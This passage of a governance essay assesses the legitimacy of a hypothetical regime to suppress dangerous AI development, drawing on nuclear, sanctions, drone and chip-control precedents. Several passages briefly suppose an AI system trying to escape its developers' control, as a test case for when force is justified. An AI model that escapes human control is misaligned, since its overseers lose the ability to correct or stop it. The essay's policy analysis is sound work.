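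The IMF can survive a few exceptions to its rules because an undeserved loan to Egypt doesn't endanger everyone. An AI regime could probably survive far fewer. Its founders' allies would have the least to fear from breaking the rules and might also have the best access to chips, so the projects the regime was most tempted to overlook could be among the most dangerous.

### The hypocritical pact and the honest cartel

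If the founders of a closed pact say it exists to prevent dangerous AI but keep building the most powerful systems in the world, their conduct plainly contradicts their main goal. They might instead claim a narrower goal, such as keeping dangerous AI away from irresponsible developers. This is more defensible, since a country can reasonably let its police carry weapons that it denies to everyone else. But the founders would then have to define responsible development and meet that definition themselves. If an American laboratory skipped a required safety test because a Chinese rival was ahead, and Washington let it, the pact would be failing at the narrower goal too.

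The pact's design is also self-defeating. Its limits are secret, so a developer willing to stay below them cannot do so deliberately. And the pact exempts its founders, who are the larger source of danger.

Now suppose the founders openly announce that they intend to keep their lead in AI, explain how they will stop any project that threatens it, and then do so. Their regime passes the test of integrity because its conduct matches its goal and its procedures serve that goal. By Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning, outsiders can even be confident that it will remain good at suppressing them. The test measures an institution against goals that it chose for itself, so an institution with a bad goal can pass, and founders have some reason to promise very little.

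A cartel that openly serves only its founders can meet the integrity condition, so other conditions have to rule it out. Its lead mainly benefits the founders, so they would still have to show that it made other people safer, and outsiders would still need some way to contest the cartel's goal. But Buchanan and Keohane's argument for leaving an institution alone rests largely on the goods it provides, and an openly self-serving cartel gives up that argument. Founders who want to keep using the argument have to provide those goods. The integrity condition is therefore most useful against founders who want outsiders' support, as most do in practice.

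Integrity concerns whether anyone can rely on the regime. The familiar charge that hypocrites have no standing to complain is a different objection, because it concerns who may blame an outside developer.

### Article VI and the exemption for India

The nuclear powers have faced a similar question for more than fifty years. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the treaty's parties to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly because the United States and Russia cut theirs. Yet all five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises have kept their weapons, and China is building more.

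The negotiations have gone badly in recent years. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could fully check that the other was doing so. The treaty expired in February 2026.

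It is hard to say whether the nuclear powers have broken their promise, because they promised only to negotiate. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion. But Article VI has no deadline, no limit on the number of warheads, and no procedure for declaring a breach. The founders of an AI regime could likewise promise to work towards halting their own projects when conditions allowed, then continue them for decades without anyone being able to prove a breach. The MIRI draft is much better in this respect because its training ceiling also binds the founders.

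A different problem arises when members make an exception for a friend. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of countries that export nuclear technology, formed after India tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group's guidelines generally barred nuclear sales to countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't recognize as nuclear-weapon states, unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors. India hadn't done this and had never joined the treaty, but the group exempted it in September 2008. According to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), the proposal began as an American draft and the members adopted it by consensus.

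The exemption covered only sales for civilian facilities under inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) noted several Indian commitments, including separating civilian facilities from military ones, continuing a moratorium on nuclear tests, and not selling enrichment technology to countries that lacked it. Manmohan Singh, then India's prime minister, welcomed the exemption as recognition of the country's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" (Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

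The group followed its own procedure and made the result public, so the case against it concerns its goals. It said it wanted the "widest possible implementation" of the treaty, but it gave India one of the main rewards for joining even though India had refused to join. Its defenders could answer that the deal put more Indian reactors under inspection and drew India closer to the group's rules. That argument is reasonable, and on this evidence alone the exemption was probably not an egregious failure.

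The wording of the group's exemption is more troubling, because it names India instead of setting conditions that any country could meet. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, has no such exemption. The difference may be justified, because the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme sold its technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a third country that wanted the same terms couldn't tell whether it needed a better non-proliferation record or closer ties with the United States. An AI regime that exempted, say, a Gulf state with many American-owned data centres would raise the same doubt, unless it published criteria that others could meet.

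### The purpose of American chip controls

American export controls on AI chips are one government's policy rather than a global institution, but they use one of the main tools a suppression regime would need, and the government's actions can be compared with its stated reasons.

On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security argues that cloud computing makes it possible to get around the existing controls. A ban on shipping chips to a country achieves much less if its companies can rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. The bureau adds that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, as long as nobody exploits it in ways that threaten US national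 security.

The announcement doesn't mention China, but ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) identified it as the target. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might end up elsewhere. Sales to qualifying companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports them.

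Closing the rental loophole clearly fits the stated purpose. The exclusion for American companies is harder to judge. The US government can audit and prosecute American companies more easily, so it may be trusting the buyers it can best supervise. But the exclusion also gives an American cloud company in São Paulo an advantage over a Brazilian one in the same city. One test of which motive matters more is whether a Brazilian company that accepted equally strict audits could get the same terms.

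The government's conduct in 2025 is harder to reconcile with national security. In April it began requiring licences for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. By August it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. These payments to the US Treasury wouldn't reduce any threat to national security from Chinese access to the chips.

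Officials made a better argument than the money when they said that Chinese developers who depended on American chips would be slower to switch to Huawei's, which would help keep American technology dominant. That argument fits the goal of spreading American technology but conflicts with the goal of restricting it. A government with both goals can cite one when it tightens controls and the other when it loosens them, so critics can almost never prove that it has departed from its purpose.

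The controls are closer to the honest cartel than to the hypocritical pact. The Bureau of Industry and Security openly calls the United States the global leader in the technology and justifies the rule by American security, without claiming to protect humanity from dangerous AI. If Washington later made the same controls part of a regime to prevent human extinction, it would be claiming a much larger purpose, and selling exceptions for a share of the revenue would then be a serious failure of integrity.

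### Commitments that outsiders could check

A regime could make its integrity easier to judge by ranking its goals. If the treaty put preventing catastrophe above preserving anyone's lead, outsiders could object whenever the founders reversed that order. The founders would also need a numerical limit on their own training and a date for meeting it. Otherwise, their promise would resemble Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits its parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament but sets no numerical limit or fixed deadline.

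Somebody would then have to inspect the founders. The first START treaty, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, is an encouraging precedent. Wasil and colleagues describe how it let each country station inspectors around the clock at some of the other's facilities to check every vehicle large enough to carry a prohibited item. Rivals have a strong motive to catch each other cheating, so a clean report from American inspectors in Chinese data centres would be good evidence that China had stopped, and vice versa.

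Rivalry between the founders would protect third countries much less, because both founders might gain from treating Brazil unfairly. They might also keep their disputes private, as the United States and Russia did under START. That treaty's joint commission met confidentially and shared agreed outcomes only with the two countries' agencies. Some inspectors should therefore come from other countries.

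Separating the people who find violations from those who punish them would also help. The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, 22 of them elected, while the Security Council decides on UN sanctions. Under a similar arrangement, a founder could still shield a friend from punishment, but it couldn't so easily prevent a finding that the friend had broken the rules.

Stone found that the IMF's suspensions mostly followed technical criteria, but that politics influenced how the Executive Board decided to end them. This suggests that an AI regime should also fix in advance both what triggers a penalty and what an offender must do to get its chips back. Any exemptions should depend on published criteria.

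Finally, the regime could publish the dates of each violation, penalty and restoration. Stone could study favouritism at the IMF partly because its loan payments showed roughly when suspensions began and ended. An AI regime would probably have too few cases for a similar statistical analysis, so it would also have to explain each decision, including any decision not to act on a violation it had found.

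## Accountability to outsiders: who can check the regime

Inspection reports and published penalties protect an outside AI project only if someone other than the founders can use them. A laboratory in Brazil, for example, gains little from a treaty's promises if only the founders' employees can judge whether the founders kept them.

### Standards, information and sanctions

Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into three parts: standards for officials to meet, information that lets other people judge whether they met them, and the power to penalize officials who fail. Keohane had used a similar definition in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, which describes eight ways of holding power to account. Democratic societies use all eight, but some of the eight are not themselves democratic. An unelected judge can overrule a minister, for example, so a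 regime without voters might still have to answer to someone.

A suppression regime could fail on any of the three elements of accountability. A closed pact lacks published standards, so a developer can't complain that inspectors misapplied its limits. The MIRI draft has clear standards, but most of the information would go to its technical body and its Executive Council rather than to outsiders.

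Sanctions are the hardest part, because few outsiders can penalize the United States or China. The most likely exceptions are the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines. If the founders bombed a laboratory on poor evidence, the Dutch parliament could press its government to let ASML sell to outsiders again, and the founders would have to take that seriously. Nigeria could make no such threat and would have to hope that Dutch politicians cared about Nigerian laboratories.

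### Narrow and broad accountability

Buchanan and Keohane think the problem with global institutions is usually whom they are accountable to, rather than a lack of accountability, as critics often claim. Their main example is the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors and must act in line with their interests, at least when the donors agree. The people affected by its rules have no guarantee of a meaningful say. Making the Bank more accountable to the same donors might only entrench its faults.

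This kind of accountability is narrow because outsiders cannot contest its terms. Suppose American and Chinese officials check every month that their inspectors have stopped all training above 10^24 FLOP. By this standard, the inspectors have done well if they caught every such run. Broad accountability would let Nigeria argue that medical models deserve a higher ceiling, that its own experts should see the inspection reports, and that an inspector who closes a hospital's project should answer for the effect on patients.

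Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting notice and comment, a procedure from domestic administrative law in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's objections before adopting it. The MIRI draft gives ordinary parties something similar, because the Executive Council must consider the changes they suggest. It doesn't extend this to non-parties, though the rules apply to them too. The founders would give up little by including non-parties, because they would keep the final decision, but this also means they could reject every objection.

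### What a refusal to disclose suggests

Three epistemic virtues make this kind of challenge possible. An institution should produce reliable information about whatever it wants people to coordinate on. It should give its current overseers the information they need in a form they can use. It should also be able to revise the terms of its accountability, which requires informing its critics as well as its overseers. An AI regime would therefore have to state its limits clearly enough for a developer to obey them, report its inspectors' findings to member governments, and give a university in São Paulo enough information to argue that the limits are wrong.

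Releasing data wouldn't be enough to let outsiders check the regime. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people must be able to get the information without unreasonable expense or effort, that someone must organise and interpret it, and that it must reach people who are motivated to use it. Millions of lines of chip-usage logs wouldn't help a health ministry find out whether the regime had shut down the ministry's software supplier by mistake.

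Outsiders can usually tell more easily whether an institution answers questions than whether it behaves well. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to a used-car buyer. If the seller won't let a mechanic examine the car, the buyer can reasonably infer that something is wrong with it, even without knowing what. For the same reason, persistent secrecy is enough to create a presumption of illegitimacy under their standard.

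Insiders will still know more than anyone else, but they don't know exactly what outsiders know. One group may have satellite photographs, another may have talked to a former employee, and a third may be good at putting such evidence together. Officials can't predict when this will produce a damaging story, so they have a reason to behave well even when nobody seems to be watching. Buchanan and Keohane call this "productive uncertainty". A suppression regime would face some of it, because chip dealers, power companies, cloud customers and departing inspectors would each see parts of what it did.

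Outside observers of the secret American drone programme in Pakistan could establish that a strike had happened much more easily than whom it had killed. From 2004 to late 2014, the *Long War Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted similar numbers of strikes, 373 and 402. But the *Journal* counted 156 civilian deaths, while the Bureau counted between 416 and 953. Cyber sabotage would be even harder to study, because a corrupted training run leaves no visible damage and may look like an ordinary hardware fault.

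The regime could also weaken its own critics. Buchanan and Keohane say that external epistemic actors must have interests and commitments that don't coincide too closely with the institution's. A ban on advanced AI research would leave few people outside the regime with current expertise, and those few might be under surveillance or hoping for jobs as inspectors. They would also lack the computing power to test a claim that models above some limit were dangerous. To have credible critics, the regime might have to fund them through an endowment it couldn't withdraw, and license some to run supervised experiments.

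### Secrets and cleared reviewers

The used-car argument works because an honest seller has little reason to refuse the mechanic, but the founders of a suppression regime would have good reasons to refuse some requests. If they published how they found a hidden data centre, they would help the next developer hide one. Explaining why a training method was dangerous might teach people to use it. Even a precise list of forbidden algorithms would show developers which ones worked.

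Buchanan and Keohane propose a "very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency", which allows for exceptions. They argue that better public discussion can correct the harm done by too much openness, whereas the public can't respond to secret action by officials who don't answer to it. Discussion can correct the harm from most embarrassing documents, but it can't make people forget a published method for building dangerous AI.

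Buchanan and Keohane have also accepted considerable secrecy in practice. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* applies the Complex Standard to the UN Security Council and rates it poorly on transparency, because its most important negotiations take place in secret. They don't dispute that an open Council might fail altogether, with members playing to outside audiences instead of reaching agreement. The Council also falls short on accountability, since no court can review its decisions and the permanent members face few consequences for misusing their vetoes. Buchanan and Keohane still judge it legitimate, largely because careful studies find that peacekeeping works.

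A suppression regime could cite this as a precedent, but the comparison isn't very favourable to it. Peacekeeping happened in the open, so people could study its effects. Buchanan and Keohane also think the Council's main fault is that it fails to act, as in Rwanda. Outsiders would have much more to fear from a suppression regime's actions than from its failures to act, and secrecy would hide those actions.

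The founders could meet most of the demand for information by treating different secrets differently:

| Who could see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The limits, the grounds for enforcement, the appeal procedure, the founders' own training totals, and the date, method and known casualties of each action |
| Reviewers with security clearance | The intelligence behind a decision, test results for a suspect model, and the locations of chips |
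| The few officials who need it | The names of informants, software flaws still in use for surveillance, and the timing of a coming operation |

Some of this information would need to stay secret only for a time. The date of a raid is a secret only until the raid happens, and a software flaw stops being useful once its maker fixes it. A treaty could therefore make secrecy expire unless a reviewer agreed to extend it.

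Cleared reviewers would also restore much of the used-car argument's strength. Suppose, using invented numbers, that outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a regime is sound. If 90% of sound regimes and all unsound ones would refuse to publish their evidence, a refusal lowers that chance only to 47%. But if the regime could instead show its evidence to a cleared reviewer, and only 10% of sound regimes would refuse, compared with 80% of unsound ones, a refusal lowers the chance to 11%. Outsiders should therefore treat a regime's refusal to let anyone independent see its evidence as a much stronger sign that it is unsound than a refusal to publish everything.

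Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already has a version of this arrangement. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

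### The 2004 scheme for preventive force

Two years before they published the Complex Standard, Buchanan and Keohane had already designed checks for one kind of coercion. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, consider military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. Many strikes on AI laboratories would fit this description. They argue that such force can be justified only within a framework of rules that makes both its supporters and its opponents accountable. Their scheme has four steps:

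1. The states that want to act sign a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. They present their evidence to the UN Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body evaluate them afterwards.
3. After the action, that body examines whether supporters and opponents told the truth beforehand, and whether the force was proportionate.
4. Depending on what it finds, either the states that attacked or the states that opposed the attack face sanctions.

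If the Council blocks the action, its proponents can take their case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own checks before and after the action.

Two details are meant to stop powerful states from escaping the consequences of an unjustified attack. A state might promise to compensate the victims and then not pay, so it could put the money in escrow beforehand, as in the 1981 settlement of the US–Iran hostage crisis. A permanent member of the Council might also veto a finding against itself. The Council could prevent this by agreeing in advance to treat votes on the evaluators and their report as procedural, because procedural decisions need only nine of fifteen votes and can't be vetoed.

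Both ideas would improve the MIRI draft. Under that draft, either founder could probably block a finding of misuse against itself, and there is no fund for victims. Other parts of the scheme would be harder to transfer. Presenting the evidence to fifteen governments might warn the developer, who could copy the model and move it within hours. A small panel of cleared reviewers would be less likely to leak.

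The later evaluation also depends on what evidence the attack leaves. *The Preventive Use of Force* observes that nine months after invading Iraq in 2003, the United States had shown neither that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction nor that there had been good reason to think so. If the founders seized an AI model, they could let independent experts test whether it had been dangerous, whereas an airstrike might leave nothing to test. The founders should therefore prefer seizure for the sake of accountability, apart from any lives it might save.

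Penalties for wrongly opposing an attack make sense for AI in some cases. If China vouched for a friendly country's laboratory and inspectors later found a system that had nearly escaped human control, China could lose money or a vote. But if the system had killed everyone, nobody would be left to impose the penalty. Because the scheme can punish every kind of unjustified attack but only the less serious failures to attack, the founders might reasonably worry that it would make them too reluctant to attack.

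The philosopher Steven Lee (2005) raises a more basic objection in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*. He argues that anyone who defends preventive force must show how its target could be morally liable to attack when the aggression is only expected, and that Buchanan and Keohane never do. If he is right, better procedures can't solve the problem, because a fair committee could still approve an attack on people who have done nothing to deserve it. Lee also notes that the reviewing body wouldn't be a court. It might become one, but too slowly to provide legal justification for states that want to intervene now.

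In their reply to Lee, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), Buchanan and Keohane described their position as the claim that preventive force could be justified if an appropriate institutional process led to the decision to use it. Their 2004 article also cites the criminal law on conspiracy, which suggests a more direct answer, since conspirators may be liable for what they have agreed to do even if they have hurt nobody.

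Lee's objection is weaker when a developer is already running a system that could escape, because running it endangers people without any further decision to attack. The objection is much stronger when a project has only passed a training limit, since even an impartial review of its computing records wouldn't show that it had endangered anyone.

The founders might appeal to what the philosopher Michael Walzer called a "supreme emergency", one so grave that the usual rules of war no longer apply. Lee rejects this argument for weapons of mass destruction, partly because Walzer reserves the exception for much greater threats. Human extinction would certainly be great enough. But Lee also objects that the exception concerns how a state may fight a war, not whether it may start one, and that objection would still apply.

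The international relations scholar Christian Reus-Smit criticised the scheme's last resort, the coalition of democracies, because it would give some states a right to use force that others lacked, replacing the legal equality of states with a formal hierarchy. Buchanan and Keohane later became sceptical of such coalitions too, mainly for practical reasons. In their paper on the Security Council, they say that democratic leaders may discount the harm they do to foreigners, and that Russia and China would probably see a democratic coalition as an alliance against them. They add that, under one prominent proposal, members would promise not to use force against each other, which would exempt the interveners from intervention. The closed pact has the same defect because it also exempts its founders.

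### The 2015 proposal on drones

Buchanan and Keohane returned to the subject when the United States was using armed drones in several countries, and summarised their proposal in *It's Time for an International Drone Accountability Regime* (Just Security, 2015). They worried that drones made it easier to violate other states' sovereignty, resort to force too readily, and kill civilians without anyone finding out. All three worries apply to sabotaging AI projects, which is cheap, risks none of the attacker's own people, and is easy to deny.

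The plan would create an informal body rather than rely on a binding treaty, because Buchanan and Keohane thought the major powers wouldn't sign one. The body would have an Assembly of States, a Transnational Council of organisations such as the Red Cross, and an Ombudsperson, an official who investigates complaints. Where possible, a state would get authorization before a strike. If it hadn't, it would have to publish a plausible justification within two weeks. It would also keep a written record of every strike, including its first casualty estimate and any later corrections.

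People who thought they or their associates had been wrongly targeted could complain directly to the Ombudsperson, as could states, human rights groups and drone operators. The Ombudsperson could publicise complaints and start a process for compensation. Letting operators complain is especially useful for an AI regime, because an engineer who helped plan a cyberattack might be the only person outside the leadership who knew that it had also disabled a hospital.

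The body would have the information and perhaps the standards to judge a state's conduct, but its only sanction would be the damage its findings did to that state's reputation. It couldn't compel anyone to do anything, which is a serious weakness if the accused are the United States and China.

The political scientist Neta Crawford objected that national regulation should come first, since one country was then carrying out nearly all the drone strikes and its legislature and public barely supervised them. Crawford also questioned why the plan covered drones but not raids or cruise missiles used for the same purpose, and warned that regulating one method of targeted killing might make the whole practice look more acceptable. Buchanan and Keohane had argued in the proposal that national regulation would be inadequate without international pressure, because elected leaders find it hard to resist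 their security agencies and tend to give too little weight to foreigners.

Both sides have a point about AI. Congress could demand reports on American sabotage long before any treaty existed, but it would have little reason to ask about a laboratory in Nigeria. Crawford's complaint about singling out one method is harder to answer. If a regime had to justify airstrikes in public but not cyberattacks, its officials would have a strong incentive to use cyberattacks. The regime should therefore have to explain why it stopped a project, whatever method it used.

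The political scientist Janina Dill (2015) raises a different problem in *The Informal Regulation of Drones and the Formal Legal Regulation of War*, asking how informal rules for drones would relate to the binding law of war. If they are weaker than the law, they undermine it. If they are stricter, states are less likely to accept them, and someone has to explain why drones deserve special treatment. If they are the same, they seem redundant. Dill allows that stricter rules could make sense if drones are unusual, and that restating existing duties could help if it made states more likely to obey them.

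Buchanan and Keohane say their plan would help enforce the law of war without making exceptions to it. Dill's first worry applies more strongly to the MIRI draft, which lets parties attack a state that has attacked nobody. International law generally permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Unless the founders got that approval, an Ombudsperson who checked only whether they had followed their own treaty could certify illegal attacks.

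### Two institutions that list outsiders

The drone plan modeled its Ombudsperson on an existing UN office. The Security Council keeps a list of people it associates with al-Qaeda, and every state must freeze their assets. For years a committee of the Council's members chose the names, often based on secret intelligence, and the people on the list could not appeal to an independent body at the UN. One of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi, sued in Europe. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on his assets, partly because he had been unable to see or answer the evidence. The Council created the Ombudsperson the following year.

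Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge who was the first to hold the office, persuaded governments to share information about their reasons, discussed the case with the person concerned, and reported to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or one of its members refers the case to the full Council. One hostile government therefore can't keep a name on the list merely by withholding its agreement in the committee.

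By 2013 Prost's reviews had led to the removal of 26 people, including Kadi. Some may have been listed for good reasons that no longer applied, and people with hopeless cases may not have asked for a review. Still, 26 removals in about three years suggest that a committee working from secret evidence, with nobody to check it, will keep many names it can't defend. A suppression regime would choose its targets in much the same way.

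The Ombudsperson's office also shows that an independent person can review intelligence without publishing it, which removes the founders' best excuse for having no appeal. But the process is too slow to copy directly. Kadi spent about eleven years on the list, and an AI project that waited one year would probably lose its staff and much of the value of its chips. The Ombudsperson also can't award compensation. And the Council created the office only after a court it didn't control had made the old system hard to enforce in Europe. If no court could interfere with a suppression regime's chip embargo, the founders would be under less pressure to create a similar office.

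The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a closer match in one respect, because it began as a small group that coerced countries outside it. The G7 set it up in 1989 to combat money laundering. In 2000 it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of them members. Banks became wary of dealing with them, and the task force could ask its members to impose further restrictions on those that didn't reform. All of them eventually came off the list, usually by passing new laws.

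Those countries got more than a closed pact would offer. The task force published its criteria in advance, let them comment on draft reports, and explained what they had to change. But they had no part in writing the criteria. The task force wrote them, accused countries of failing to meet them, and ruled on those accusations itself. Its own members evaluated one another under a separate system with no comparable blacklist.

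Objections from outsiders and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) helped change this. The task force stopped adding names under the old procedure, and non-members now take part through regional bodies that evaluate their own members against the same standards. It has since put full members on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. This is roughly what Buchanan and Keohane mean by revising the terms of accountability. But the change took years, and the outsiders had help from the IMF, whose cooperation the task force wanted. Outsiders to an AI regime would also need an ally that the founders couldn't easily ignore.

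### What a stopped project could get

A developer whose project the regime has stopped needs notice of the rule, reasons for the decision, an appeal to someone who didn't make it, and compensation if it was wrong. These protections could differ greatly between the two test designs.

| | Closed pact | Open coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A private warning at most | Published limits, and time to pause before enforcement |
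| Reasons | Whatever the founders choose to say | A written summary, with the full evidence going to a cleared reviewer |
| Appeal | To the founders who made the decision | To an Ombudsperson whom the founders can't overrule alone |
| Compensation | A discretionary payment, probably secret | A claim on money the founders have already put in escrow |

The founders of a closed pact could choose to warn a developer, listen to its objections and quietly pay for ruined equipment. But the developer couldn't insist on any of this, and if the founders sabotaged its computers without admitting it, the developer might not even know whom to ask. The founders could improve the developer's position only by acknowledging the pact and publishing its limits, which would mean the pact was no longer closed.

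An open coalition could promise all four to non-members as well as members, though it would have to make some exceptions. Giving advance notice usually does little harm, because a developer that learns it is over the limit can stop. But if there is strong evidence that a system is about to escape, the coalition might have to act first and explain afterwards. The two-week deadline from the drone plan would then be a reasonable limit on the delay.

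The regime needs a rule for what happens while an appeal is pending. The coalition couldn't let a possibly dangerous training run continue for two months while the Ombudsperson reviewed the case. It could make the developer pause the run, seal the partly trained model and leave the chips in place. If the Ombudsperson found for the developer, work could then resume almost where it had stopped. To prevent a founder from blocking that finding, it could take effect unless every member of the coalition's council rejected it, with no referral to a body where a founder had a veto.

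Compensation would be cheap by the founders' standards. Replacing a thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for sixteen. The coalition should also pay for lost work, and for any harm to bystanders even when the attack was justified. It would owe a developer who knowingly broke a published limit nothing for the lost project, but it might owe something to one who started a legal project before the coalition lowered the limit. Money could not restore a model if the coalition had destroyed every copy, or bring back a technician killed in the strike, so a right of appeal is worth much more when the regime stops projects in ways it can undo.

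## Democratic consent and whether a coercive body needs a stricter standard

An appeal lets a developer contest the decision to stop its project, but gives the developer's country no say in whether the regime should exist. The Complex Standard covers this by treating an institution as presumptively illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to it, a condition that summaries often leave out.

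Buchanan and Keohane derive the consent requirement from self-determination. An institution that imposes rules on a democratic people without their consent seems to violate their right to govern themselves. That right has limits, since winning a vote doesn't justify a majority in persecuting a minority. So they count only the consent of democracies that do a credible job of respecting all their citizens' rights.

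Consent is also easier to check than the other conditions. As Buchanan and Keohane point out, outsiders can find out whether states have consented and whether those states are democratic, even when they can't tell whether an institution is doing any good.

### Whose consent the regime would have

A closed pact would have the consent of one democracy at most, since China isn't one. Even American consent would be doubtful, because Congress and the voters can't go on consenting to an agreement they don't know exists.

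An open coalition might win over dozens of democracies, but it would also have to keep their consent. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could periodically reaffirm the treaty that created an institution. The MIRI draft's exit terms, which include giving up advanced chipmaking equipment, would make it hard to tell whether a state that reaffirmed the treaty really supported it. South Korea might stay in for ten years because it approved of the regime, or just because it was unwilling to dismantle its chip industry. Reaffirmation would be better evidence of consent if a departing member could keep, under inspection, the hardware it needed for ordinary purposes.

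Someone would also have to decide which states count. Karlsson Schaffer asks whether democracy should be a yes-or-no matter or a question of degree, and the answer could change whether the regime meets the standard. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, counted 88 democracies in 2024 but only 29 liberal ones, and it classed India as an autocracy that holds elections. India's refusal would seriously weaken the regime's claim to legitimacy if the founders weighted states by population, but it would not count if they used V-Dem's list. They should therefore choose a list before they know which states will refuse.

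Taiwan presents a different problem because China claims it as its own territory and would probably object to its signing as a state. Taiwan is a democracy, and its chip factories would make its cooperation more important to the regime than almost any other member's. The WTO avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and an AI regime might need a similar arrangement to obtain Taiwan's consent.

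### Consent under a chip embargo

Signatures from every democracy would be little evidence of real consent if none of them had an acceptable alternative to signing. Buchanan and Keohane cite the legal scholar Richard Steinberg's study of the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, as showing that poor countries' consent was merely nominal because their alternatives were so unattractive. The United States and the European Community had helped make them so by withdrawing from the old trade agreement, which meant that a country that rejected the new one would lose its guaranteed access to American and European markets.

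The founders of a suppression regime could do the same with chips. A country that can buy advanced chips today would lose that access when the embargo began and regain it by joining. Joining would only restore what the founders had taken away, though they might call the restored access a reward for membership.

Countries wouldn't face equal pressure to join. Washington has pressed the Dutch government over chipmaking machines for years, but the regime needs those machines, so Dutch agreement would be better evidence of support than Kenya's. The founders could make every country's agreement more informative by asking for it before the embargo began and by guaranteeing that countries that refused would still get chips for hospitals and other civilian uses. If most democracies joined on those terms, critics would have trouble dismissing their consent as forced.

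No democracy has yet had to decide whether to accept a suppression regime. The closest evidence is what leaders outside the two powers have said about who should govern AI. In February 2025 Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the AI summit in Paris that governing AI required a collective global effort and should also ensure access for everyone, especially in the global South. At Davos in January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned other middle powers that countries without a seat at the table would be on the menu. He said Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies so that it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers".

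Neither leader was responding to a two-power AI deal, and both spoke before the United States and China agreed to talk. Their remarks suggest that consent to a closed pact would be hard to win, but they don't suggest that India or Canada would reject a coalition that gave them a vote.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development on safety grounds and for cooperation with China, but also for keeping American restrictions on chip sales to China. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". If China helped to impose a similar embargo on India, Indian officials could make almost the same complaint.

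### Whether the founders may disregard a dangerous democracy

Buchanan and Keohane say that when a democracy is waging an unjust war, its opposition can't by itself discredit an institution that exists to restrain such wars. The founders of a suppression regime would want to extend this exception to a democracy running a dangerous AI project.

The extension is reasonable when the danger is clear. Suppose independent experts confirmed that an Indian system had already tried to escape its developers' control, and the Indian government opposed the regime because it wanted to keep the system running. The government's opposition would be a poor reason to doubt the regime's legitimacy.

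The case is much weaker if the Indian project has only passed a training limit. The UN Charter forbids aggression, so whether a government is in the wrong about a war usually doesn't depend on one institution's judgment. States have no comparable agreement about how much AI training is too much. If the regime set the limit and then disregarded every state that exceeded it, it could disqualify any democracy that thought the limit was wrong. Asking for consent would then be pointless, since the regime would be ignoring the states most likely to disagree.

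The exception would also apply to the founders. The United States hosts many of the world's most advanced projects, so if those projects are dangerous, neither American opposition to a halt nor American approval of a pact that exempts them deserves much weight.

Even a justified exception would show only that India's objection didn't count against the regime. It wouldn't entitle the founders to use force against India. It also wouldn't let them disregard Norway and Kenya if those countries had no advanced projects and still refused, because the founders couldn't attribute their refusal to a wish to build dangerous AI.

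In work on climate change, the philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed a more general rule that requires state consent but expects a state that refuses to join a morally required effort to have an acceptable explanation. On this view, a government that doubted the evidence about AI, or thought the burdens unfair, could refuse. Others could fairly put pressure on a government that just hoped to profit from everyone else's restraint. The rule would need a neutral judge, since the founders would be tempted to reject every explanation.

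### Note 11 and bodies that coerce

Even if the regime won the consent of most democracies, it would still be using force against projects in countries that had refused. In footnote 11 of their article, Buchanan and Keohane raise a doubt about whether their standard suits such a body.

In a note, Buchanan and Keohane set aside the strong, state-centred idea of legitimacy because global governance institutions "generally do not wield coercive power". Elsewhere in the article, they say that the design and major actions of these institutions require the consent of states. A suppression regime would differ on both counts, since its main actions would be to coerce states that hadn't consented.

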